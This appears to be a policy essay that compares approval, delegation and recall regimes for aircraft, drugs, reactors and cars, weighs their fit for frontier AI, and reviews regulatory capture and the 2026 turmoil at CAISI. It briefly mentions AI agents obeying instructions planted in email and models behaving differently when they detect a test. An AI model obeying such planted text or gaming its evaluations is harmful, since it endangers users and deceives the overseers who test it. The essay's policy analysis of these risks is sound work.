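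Business customers would probably use some test results. A company that lets an AI agent read its email has good reason to avoid one that obeys malicious instructions planted in a message, a weakness CAISI measured in DeepSeek's models. Governments could also apply pressure as customers. The Federation suggests using procurement rules to get face recognition companies to enter public tests, and a similar rule could require a CAISI evaluation for any frontier model that a federal agency buys. Such a rule wouldn't affect a developer that doesn't want government contracts. AI insurers also can't do what boiler insurers did until they have enough losses to learn from.

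For the worst dangers, the hardest condition to meet is that accidents be visible. Boilers exploded often enough, and with obvious enough causes, for engineers and insurers to learn from them, and each explosion did limited damage. AI already causes frequent smaller failures, and public measurement could help with those in a similar way. But a biological attack that a model made possible might not be preceded by smaller ones, and investigators might never establish the model's part in it. Massachusetts wrote its boiler rules after an explosion killed 58 people in one factory, but if a legislature waited for a biological attack before it wrote rules for AI, that attack might kill far more.

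## What do regulators of aircraft, medicines, nuclear plants and cars show?

A regulator can act before an accident happens if companies need its permission to sell. In the United States, the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors need that permission, but carmakers decide for themselves whether a new model meets the law and must recall it if it turns out to be faulty. Flying and driving have both become much safer under these two systems, so approval before sale isn't the only way to make a dangerous product safer.

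### Aircraft

An American airline can't fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has issued a type certificate for the design. The manufacturer and the agency first agree which safety rules apply and how to test for each one. The manufacturer then uses calculations, laboratory tests and flights to show that the design complies, and the FAA must find that it does. This usually takes five to eight years, according to the *Official Report* of the Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process (2020). Each finished plane also needs its own airworthiness certificate.

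The FAA continues to oversee a design after approving it. From 2013 to 2017 it issued 1,809 airworthiness directives, or about one a day. These are binding orders to inspect or repair products already in use, so even the FAA's slow and careful approval process misses many faults.

U.S. airlines have an excellent safety record. Deaths fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal 2019. The 1996 figure is unusually high because three crashes killed about 500 people that year, but from 2010 to 2018 the airlines had only one passenger death in more than 90 million flights. The Special Committee credits technology, training, procedures and oversight together, and nobody has measured how much certification alone contributed.

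#### Delegation and the 737 MAX

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of every design, so it authorizes some of the manufacturers' own employees to check on its behalf. Boeing pays its authorized representatives, but they are supposed to act for the government when they do certification work. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft. The FAA is meant to delegate routine items and check the new and critical ones itself.

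The 737 MAX was an update of a plane that the FAA first certified in 1967, so Boeing applied for an amended certificate, which limited the review to the changes and whatever they affected. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the plane.

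One of the changes was software called MCAS. The MAX had larger engines, which altered how it handled, and MCAS compensated by pushing the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was pitched too steeply. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. During development, Boeing also raised the amount that MCAS could move the plane's stabilizer at a time from 0.6 degrees to up to 2.5. Pilots didn't know that the system existed. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds, but when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

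On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It left the planes in service while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

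The investigators disagreed about whether the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing. The House committee's Democratic staff concluded that it had. They found that Boeing's representatives had raised concerns about MCAS inside the company in 2016 but hadn't told the FAA, partly because no rule required it. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 percent of the representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure". The Special Committee, which the Transportation Secretary had appointed, called delegation "an appropriate and effective tool", as Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says* reported. It pointed out that the FAA had kept control of the flight control system, including MCAS, for several years before handing it to Boeing's representatives. The experts it interviewed said that applying for an entirely new certificate wouldn't have produced a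 safer plane.

The Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, took a position between them in 2021. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's representatives weren't independent enough. This is the most convincing account, because it explains how the FAA could have the MCAS file for years and still miss the danger. Keeping more tasks would have helped only if the FAA had also been told what Boeing's engineers knew. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and made it illegal to interfere with authorized representatives. An AI law that relied on company employees or private evaluators would need the same rules from the start.

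The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for finished MAX planes in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. From September 2025, FAA inspectors and Boeing staff did the final checks in alternate weeks. The two groups reached similar findings, so the FAA let Boeing resume issuing them in July 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). A national technical agency could test private AI evaluators the same way, though people tend to be careful when they know an inspector will check the next batch.

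#### What carries over to AI

The FAA's timetable is too slow for AI. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reported that the agency approved the largest version, the MAX 10, on October 20, after extensive reviews and thousands of hours of test flights. Boeing had planned to deliver the first one six years earlier, in 2020, and frontier AI developers release several generations of models in that time.

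Amended certificates, which let an agency examine only what has changed since the last version, suit aircraft better than AI models. Engineers can replace an aircraft's engines without changing its doors, but further training can alter billions of a model's parameters at once. Evaluators can't identify a part that stayed the same, so they have to repeat at least the most important tests on the whole model. Even in machines with separate parts, examining only the changes can miss dangers, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX, where the danger came from the way the new software, an old sensor and the pilots' habits worked together.

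### Medicines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a company to show that a new drug is safe and that it works. After laboratory and animal tests, the company usually runs three phases of trials on people:

1. Phase 1 gives the drug to roughly 20 to 100 people to find a safe dose.
2. Phase 2 gives it to as many as several hundred patients to see whether it has the intended effect and what side effects are common.
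3. Phase 3 usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients, whom the researchers assign to the groups at random.

The FDA then reviews the results and decides whether the company can sell the drug and for which conditions. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved.

Even a large trial will often miss a rare harm. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, the chance that a trial of 3,000 people will include no case is (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74 percent. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. An FDA scientist and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

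#### The 1962 rule

Until 1962, a company had to show only that its drug was safe, and it could start selling if the FDA didn't object within 180 days. The law changed after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The new amendments required proof that a drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over human trials.

The old law had kept thalidomide off the American market. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the time limit for her review. The Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who believed that the 1962 rules wouldn't have stopped thalidomide either. This argument weakens the case for the efficacy rule but not for the controls on trials, because the manufacturer had given thalidomide to American doctors as an experimental drug with little supervision.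 OpenAI's plan includes a similar time limit, since it would let developers release a model if CAISI misses its deadline. Kelsey's experience suggests that the agency should at least be able to pause the deadline when a developer hasn't supplied what the agency needs.

The best-known estimate of the rule's cost comes from the economist Sam Peltzman. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient that nobody has sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened under the old law, he used a simple model:

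n = k × (N* − N)

Here n is the number of new drugs in a year, N* is the number of drugs companies want available, N is the number they already have, and k is the share of the gap they close each year. Peltzman estimated N* from the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors about two years earlier. Data for 1948 to 1962 put k at about two-thirds, so if companies wanted 60 more drugs than they had, they would introduce about 40 that year. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. Peltzman therefore attributed the whole shortfall of 25 a year to the amendments.

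He then compared the benefits of the missing drugs with the money patients saved by not buying useless ones. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases, or $50 to $100 for a patient who spent $1,000. Other critics took up the idea of a "drug lag". According to an article the Cato Institute published in 1985, the cost of developing a drug had reached about $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s.

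Critics objected that Peltzman's model rests on 15 years of data and attributes everything it can't explain to the law. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules at the time. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened anyway, the American rules roughly halved research productivity, a large effect but smaller than the total decline. Peltzman argued that such comparisons understate the damage, since British companies also wanted to sell in America and might drop a drug that couldn't justify the cost of American trials.

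FDA officials also said that most of the missing drugs were minor and that the number of important advances had held steady. Peltzman had tried to answer this objection with experts' ratings of drugs, and got the same overall result. But his article left out drug safety, and later evidence suggests that useless drugs were common. The FDA had outside scientists review the medicines it had allowed before 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. The amendments probably delayed useful drugs, but Peltzman's estimate of the net cost is too uncertain to show whether they were worth it.

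#### User fees and deadlines

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviews, and the agency promised to decide faster. In fiscal 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was almost $4.7 million. Fees from all the industries the FDA regulates now fund nearly half of its budget and about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs.

The average FDA review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The agency hired hundreds of reviewers with the money, which probably explains much of the improvement.

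The effect on safety is less clear. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that more flexible deadlines and stable growth in the agency's resources might make drugs safer. The FDA disputed the study and prepared a rebuttal, according to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*, but Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in 2012. Reviewers may have spent the longest on the riskiest drugs, in which case the deadline didn't cause all of the difference.

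The overall rate of safety withdrawals barely changed after the fees began. The Government Accountability Office found that companies withdrew 3.1 percent of the drugs approved in the eight years before and 3.5 percent of those approved in the eight years after. In 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety had led to the loss of at most 56,000. The fees therefore seem to have done more good than harm. For an AI agency, the lesson is to provide enough reviewers to meet a deadline before imposing one.

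#### What carries over to AI

An uplift study is AI's closest equivalent to a phase 3 trial because it has a comparison group. Developers could also release models in phases, starting with a few trusted users. But a developer can change a model every month, while a pill's chemistry stays the same after approval. Drug trials also measure harm mainly to the patients who take the drug, and no trial can ethically measure how many people an attacker would kill with a model's help.

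Carpenter and Carson Ezell argued in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that drug-style approval would fit frontier AI badly if governments simply copied it, because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, and many companies may contribute to one system. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favorable to approval of frontier models, but recommends several preparations before a government tries it. It also notes that the FDA had authorized more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Those devices have specific uses, such as finding tumors in scans, so the agency can compare their answers with the right ones.

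The FDA partly addresses the problem of frequent updates by letting the maker of an AI medical device submit a plan for the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. An AI agency could do the same for changes to a chatbot's tone or speed, but require new tests whenever an update improved its dangerous abilities. Developers can't always predict which abilities an update will improve, so they would have to run some tests after every update.

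### Nuclear plants

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and it also developed and made nuclear weapons. During the 1960s, critics said that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and the location of plants were too weak. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), by 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate promotion from regulation. President Ford signed the law that split the agency on October 11, 1974. The NRC took over regulation on January 19, 1975, and a separate research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over development. Wellock and Boyle (2025) give the full history.

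CAISI has a milder form of the same conflict, since it tests American companies' models and also defends those companies against foreign regulation. The conflict matters less while CAISI only measures models, because it makes no decisions in which it could trade safety for growth. If CAISI gained the power to block models, Congress would have good reason to move the promotional work elsewhere.

#### Licensing times and costs

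Under the original system, a power company needed an NRC permit to build a reactor and a separate license to run it, so it could spend billions on a plant and then fail to get permission to operate it. Since 1989 a company has also been able to apply for a single license covering both, and a manufacturer can get a standard design certified in advance. NRC engineers review the application, an independent committee of experts advises on safety, and the public can ask for a hearing.

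The NRC charges for this work by the hour. The rate in fiscal 2025 was $318, and Congress ordered a lower rate of $148 for developers of advanced reactors. A review that took 100,000 staff hours would cost $31.8 million at the full rate and $14.8 million at the lower one. Preparing the application can cost far more. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it had spent over $500 million on its application. The NRC then took about three and a half years to approve the design. In 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

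Critics say that the NRC made reactors too expensive to build. They point out that the first reactor to go from application to operation under the NRC, Vogtle 3 in Georgia, opened in 2023, 48 years after the agency began work. A regulator that judges only the risks of nuclear power has little reason to count the deaths from air pollution when a utility burns coal instead. Congress partly accepted this criticism in 2024, when it told the NRC to revise its mission so that regulation wouldn't unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

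But regulation wasn't the only cause of the industry's decline. Costs were already rising before the NRC existed. Jessica Lovering and colleagues found in 2016 that construction costs per unit of capacity, excluding interest, nearly tripled among American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made any project that took ten years much more expensive. Utilities canceled more than 100 planned reactors.

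In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT broke down the costs of American nuclear plants from 1976 onward and found that factors such as engineering work and labor supervision caused over half of the increase up to 1987. The cost of the containment building, a thick shell around the reactor, had more than doubled by 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Some of the engineering and supervision also served safety rules, so the study doesn't show that the NRC was blameless, but poor productivity on building sites clearly contributed.

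Recent projects support the same conclusion. The NRC took about four years to license Vogtle's two new reactors, but building them took another 11 to 12 years and cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. A rule on aircraft impacts forced some redesign, but builders also began with incomplete plans, and the main contractor went bankrupt. France has a different regulator, but its Flamanville 3 reactor still took 17 years to build and cost about four times its first estimate. NuScale won approval, but rising costs led customers to cancel its first planned plant in 2023.

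#### What carries over to AI

An agency's delays could be costly for AI developers, since a frontier model may lose much of its commercial value within months. An NRC-style review of three and a half years would amount to a ban. Developers wouldn't, however, face years of added interest on a half-built plant, as nuclear companies can.

The NRC's inspectors may be a better example for an AI agency than its licenses. The NRC stations at least two at nearly every nuclear power site, where they can watch the work and read the records. The SAFE AI Act would similarly put government evaluators inside AI companies, which would help with dangers that arise before release. But unlike a reactor, a model can leave its site, because a thief who copies its weights can run it anywhere with enough suitable chips.

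### Cars

American carmakers certify that each of their vehicles meets safety standards written by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which doesn't issue approvals itself. NHTSA has bought and tested sample vehicles since 1968, and it can investigate defects and order recalls. A manufacturer that identifies a safety defect must report it within five working days, tell owners and repair the cars free of charge.

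US law lets manufacturers choose how they check a car. NHTSA (2020) explained that its test procedures apply to its own testing, and that manufacturers don't have to design cars to suit those tests. A company can therefore introduce an unusual design before officials have invented a test for it. The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents American carmakers, calls this system "trust-but verify". In Europe and many other places, by contrast, authorities must approve a type of car before anyone can sell it.

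Deaths on American roads fell from 5.5 per 100 million miles of driving in 1966, when Congress created the system, to about 1.2 in 2024. NHTSA estimated that safety technologies connected with its standards, including seat belts, saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. Many of these gains came from the standards, which would have saved lives under either system. Most European countries have lower death rates than the United States, but their roads, speeds and driving habits differ too much to attribute this to approval before sale.

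#### The limits of recalls

Recalls often leave dangerous cars on the road. The Congressional Research Service (2017) reported that owners had only 49 percent of the vehicles repaired in recalls of more than a million. Manufacturers struggle to find so many owners and run short of parts. A recall also depends on somebody noticing the danger and admitting it. General Motors employees knew for about a decade that some ignition switches could shut off the engine and disable the airbags, but the company didn't recall the cars until 2014. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

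Software updates have made some recalls faster, but regulators still have to check that the updates solve the problem. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it sent the fix over the internet. Four months later, after further crashes in cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether it worked.

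Volkswagen's emissions cheating shows how approval before sale can fail. American law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to certify a new car's emissions, and Volkswagen wrote software that recognized the official test. Its diesel cars ran cleanly in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. Volkswagen had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide. An AI model may also behave differently when it detects a test, even if nobody planned it, so a one-time test before release is a weak safeguard unless somebody also monitors the model in use.

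#### What carries over to AI

Recall suits a closed AI model better than it suits a car. The developer controls every official copy and can repair or withdraw the model for all its customers within hours. It also has records of how people use the model, which could reveal a fault sooner than crash reports reveal one in a car. Recall is almost useless once a model's weights are public, because the developer no longer controls the copies.

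### Approval, delegation or recall?

The choice depends partly on whether anyone can undo the harm and partly on what a delay would cost. In a simple calculation, approval before release is worthwhile if:

p × c × H > m × B

Here p is the chance that a model has a flaw that will lead to disaster, c is the chance that the review catches it, and H is the damage that a later recall couldn't prevent. The delay lasts m months, and the public loses B in benefits each month.

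Suppose a new model would bring its users benefits worth $500 million a month. A three-month review would then cost them $1.5 billion. If the model has a 1 percent chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster, the expected damage is $10 billion, so the review is worth the delay if it has more than a 15 percent chance of catching the danger.

Now suppose that the same model has a 20 percent chance of giving bad financial advice that costs customers $100 million a month, and that the developer would notice and fix the fault after two months. The expected damage is $40 million. Even a perfect review would prevent far less harm than the delay would cause, so it makes more sense to release the model and fix the fault if it appears.

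| System | Harms it suits | An example in AI | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Severe and impossible to reverse | Publishing the weights of a model that can help make a pathogen | Tests that can find the danger before release |
| Delegation | Well understood, with settled ways to check for them | Weak computer security at a developer | Checkers who must tell the agency what they find, and officials who recheck some of their work |
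| Release with recall | Limited, quick to appear and possible to repair | Bad financial advice from a chatbot on the developer's servers | Prompt incident reports and control over every copy |

Rapid change favors recall over prior approval, because the developer may soon replace the approved version. There is still a case for prior approval where one release could do permanent damage. An agency could require approval and still allow frequent updates by approving a limit on specified dangerous abilities instead of each version of a model. The developer could then update a closed model every month, as long as short tests showed that it stayed within the limit, and would need a full review only to exceed it. The main difficulty would be making the short tests good enough to detect when a model exceeds the limit.

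## Would companies or politicians control the agency?

Both could, and in the United States politicians have so far exerted control more openly. During 2026 the Trump administration dropped the person chosen to head CAISI, took one of the center's announcements offline, paused its public reports and blocked two leading models, a decision that the center's tests seem to have barely affected. There is less evidence that AI companies have made a testing body serve their interests. But an agency that relies on companies for access and expertise is open to their influence, and they would have much more reason to exert it if the agency could license models.

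### Stigler's theory of regulation

Economists usually trace the theory of regulatory capture to George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, although the phrase itself doesn't appear there, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Many economists had assumed until then that governments regulate to protect the public.

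The argument starts with policies that give a few companies large gains and cost each member of the public little. In Stigler's main example, quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. That was about $25 for each of some 200 million people, too little to make it worth studying oil policy and campaigning against the quotas. Stigler put the quotas' value to the industry at about $2.5 billion in cash. If a hundred companies had shared that equally, each would have gained $25 million, enough to justify spending heavily on lobbying.

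Politicians need votes and money to stay in office, and an industry can supply both. A member of Congress who refuses favors to ten industries will face ten well-funded enemies at the next election. The voters who would pay for those favors may dislike all of them, but few will choose a candidate because of any one.

Stigler argued that established firms gain more from rules that keep rivals out than from government cash, because new firms would rush in to claim a share of the money. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board hadn't allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. Rules can also hold back substitutes. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

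Stigler's statistics were weaker than his argument. He expected larger and more urban occupations to win licensing laws earlier, but more than half of his estimates for 11 occupations could have been due to chance, and he admitted that the results weren't robust. He also saw limits to what big companies could get. The smallest oil refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they used, while the largest received only 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

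### What counts as proof of capture

An industry's profit from a rule doesn't prove that the industry captured it, since nearly every rule leaves somebody better off. Critics since Stigler have often assumed that it does, but *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a stricter standard. Anyone who claims capture must define the public interest in a way that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interests. They must also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

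Moss and Carpenter give an example from radio in the book's last chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*. In 1927 federal regulators refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from competition. Scholars long treated this as a classic case of capture. But when Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the record, they found no evidence that broadcasters had improperly influenced the decision, which listeners and radio manufacturers had also wanted.

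Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, which reduces the good a regulator does, from strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would. Suppose an agency prevents $3 billion of harm a year at a total cost of $1 billion. If industry influence destroys $500 million of the benefit, the public still gains $1.5 billion and should try to reform the agency. If industry influence destroys $2.5 billion, the public loses $500 million and should replace or abolish the agency. Carpenter and Moss suspect strong capture is rare. They also think companies now try to weaken rules ("corrosive" capture) more often than they seek rules that shut out rivals.

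Their test may be too strict. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review in The New Rambler, objects that hardly any case could pass it without controversy, and Carpenter and Moss themselves offer only airline regulation as coming close. Companies seldom write down that they mean to harm the public, so intent is hard to prove. But a looser test would let anyone who dislikes an agency call it captured and demand its abolition.

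### How AI companies could influence the agency

Frontier AI meets all three conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists as making regulatory capture more likely: fast technical change, companies that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands.

The most detailed study of the subject is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. In January and February of that year, they held 17 interviews about American policy on general-purpose AI. The interviewees were one current and one former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with Europeans. The researchers didn't approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed the interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which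 mattered most in AI.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Persuade officials which risks, measures and rules deserve attention | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials at meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund university research and lend it computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts about their models and promote favorable examples | 9 |
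| Status | Trade on officials' respect for executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Pay for sponsored articles and host events with news outlets | 7 |

Most interviewees feared weak rules or none at all, as Carpenter and Moss would expect. Only three discussed the use of AI rules to hurt competitors, and two of those played it down. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small and not random, and it included no one from the developers, so the counts reflect what informed outsiders had noticed and don't measure how far each channel changed policy. The interviews also took place before any US state had passed a law on frontier models, when there was little regulation to capture.

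Agenda-setting is a particular problem for a testing agency because a company gains a great deal if it can persuade officials to measure what it does well. One interviewee complained that companies present demographic diversity in generated text and images as the main measure of AI ethics. Another said companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they know more than anyone else.

Pre-release testing is voluntary, so a company embarrassed by a report may give the evaluators less time with its next model. This gives evaluators a reason to soften their reports even if no one asks them to. UK AISI has at least partly resisted this pressure by publishing alarming results about named models such as Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra.

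Many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned it at the companies. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led alignment work at OpenAI. Such people may share the industry's assumptions even if they have no wish to please a former employer, a problem that the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Universities aren't a fully neutral alternative. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a large majority of academic computer scientists have worked for big technology companies or received money from them, though this doesn't show that their findings are biased.

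However, companies don't seem to dominate the public record. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments to federal agencies on 40 AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than others did, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the theory that companies win by overwhelming officials with technical references. But the study didn't measure whose comments changed the rules. Developers also don't use public comments to make their most valuable offer to an AI agency, which is access to unreleased models.

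### Would licensing protect the largest developers?

A license can take a bigger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's, even when the rules do good. If an application costs $10 million in tests and staff time, that is 0.02 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10 percent for one that earns $100 million. Conversable Economist (2022), an economics blog, recounts Sam Peltzman's observation that large drug companies bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators. Peltzman also blamed the costs of the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 for the exit of many smaller banks.

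Supporters of licensing reply that a threshold can exempt small firms, as New York's registration law does. This is a good answer for most startups. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, New York's compute threshold, takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. A company that can afford this can probably afford a $10 million license. An economist Wei interviewed made much the same point about "billion-dollar training runs".

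The exemption is less useful to a company that wants to challenge the leading developers, because it has to cross the threshold to compete with them and would then lose the exemption. Delay would then hurt it more than fees, since a challenger with a single model would have nothing else to sell during a three-month review, while an established developer could keep selling its current models.

Open-weight developers of any size would be unable to comply with a license that required them to monitor how people use a model or to withdraw it on demand, because they can do neither once people have downloaded the weights. Companies that sell closed models would then face less competition from cheap substitutes, much as the railroads in Stigler's example faced less competition from trucks. That wouldn't prove capture, because legislators have a sound reason to be stricter about a release that nobody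 can reverse. Critics would also have to show that sellers of closed models had pushed the rule further than the danger justified.

Companies also lobby over the thresholds. Wei's interviewees described attempts to raise the threshold in the EU's AI Act and to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models. Two of them independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI startup Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. A high enough threshold exempts big companies as well as small ones. Accusations of capture can also be a lobbying tool, and Wei and colleagues question whether some are sincere when they come from businesses that would benefit from having no rules.

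A legislature could keep the barrier low by scaling any user fee to revenue, setting a firm deadline and requiring approval only for models with specified dangerous abilities. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the interests of schools, the health industry, lawyers and media companies, among others, so developers wouldn't be the only ones trying to influence a central regulator. Limiting the approval requirement would also give these other groups less reason to lobby, because they would gain little from an agency that dealt only with weapons, hacking and loss of control.

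### What politicians did to CAISI in 2026

The trouble at CAISI followed a dispute between the administration and Anthropic over how the Pentagon could use the company's AI in classified work. Early in 2026, talks broke down and the government labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for foreign adversaries (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)).

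In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic. MeriTalk relays a similar account from the *Washington Post*, in which the White House acted after realizing that Burns had worked at Anthropic. A Commerce Department official told the Daily Signal that the department had decided to go in a different direction, and Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked Chris Fall instead. The accounts differ on who made the decision and whether Burns had started the job.

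Fall resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a Commerce official as saying that the appointment was always temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. The department still hadn't named one in early November. In an August letter to the department, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, cited reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall (Khanna, 2026), though the evidence for this is much better for Burns than for Fall.

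On May 5, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link to the announcement led to an error message by May 11 and later redirected to CAISI's own site. Deleting the page didn't cancel the agreements, and the tests continued.

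In June the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the new executive order on testing (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). On June 30 Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let the center publish where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The pause turned out to be partial or short, since NIST now lists CAISI assessments of three Chinese models, including GLM-5.3, which came out in mid-August. But in his August letter Khanna complained that the center still wouldn't publish findings on how Chinese models manipulate content. CAISI's recent public assessments are mostly of Chinese models, so Americans can learn more from the center about those models than about the ones they are likely to use.

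#### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

The most important decision came in mid-June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter imposing export controls on Anthropic, which led to the takedown of Mythos and Fable. Amazon had raised safety concerns with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic but also sells its own models, so its motives are unclear. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later pressed Commerce to help restore access, while an economic adviser, Ryan Baasch, pushed for terms friendlier to industry.

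Reporters disagree about who was in charge. Axios put Lutnick at the center of events, while Transformer gave him a smaller part in a contest that also included several business leaders. CAISI's testers have little role in either account. Transformer cites a Politico list of seven officials who took part in the White House's first response to Mythos, none of whom worked for CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday.

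Elected officials and their appointees are entitled to make such decisions. Moss and Carpenter describe research on American mine safety in which political appointees changed how strictly inspectors enforced the law, independently of any industry influence. Voters may want appointees to do this. But the government published neither its test results for Mythos and Fable nor its full reasons for blocking them, so outsiders can't tell whether it acted because the models were dangerous, because the administration was already fighting with Anthropic, or for both reasons.

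The episode doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture by industry. A decision that took a leading American developer's models offline was hardly what the industry as a whole wanted. Although competitors may have gained from it, there is no public evidence that they sought it. But companies clearly had access to the politicians involved, and a business that can't influence an agency's scientists can try to influence the officials above them.

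#### The British institute

UK AISI has had less trouble with its government, and its findings reach the people who make decisions. Its interim director, who started in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, which probably helps it win the trust of security officials. It has continued to publish results on leading American models.

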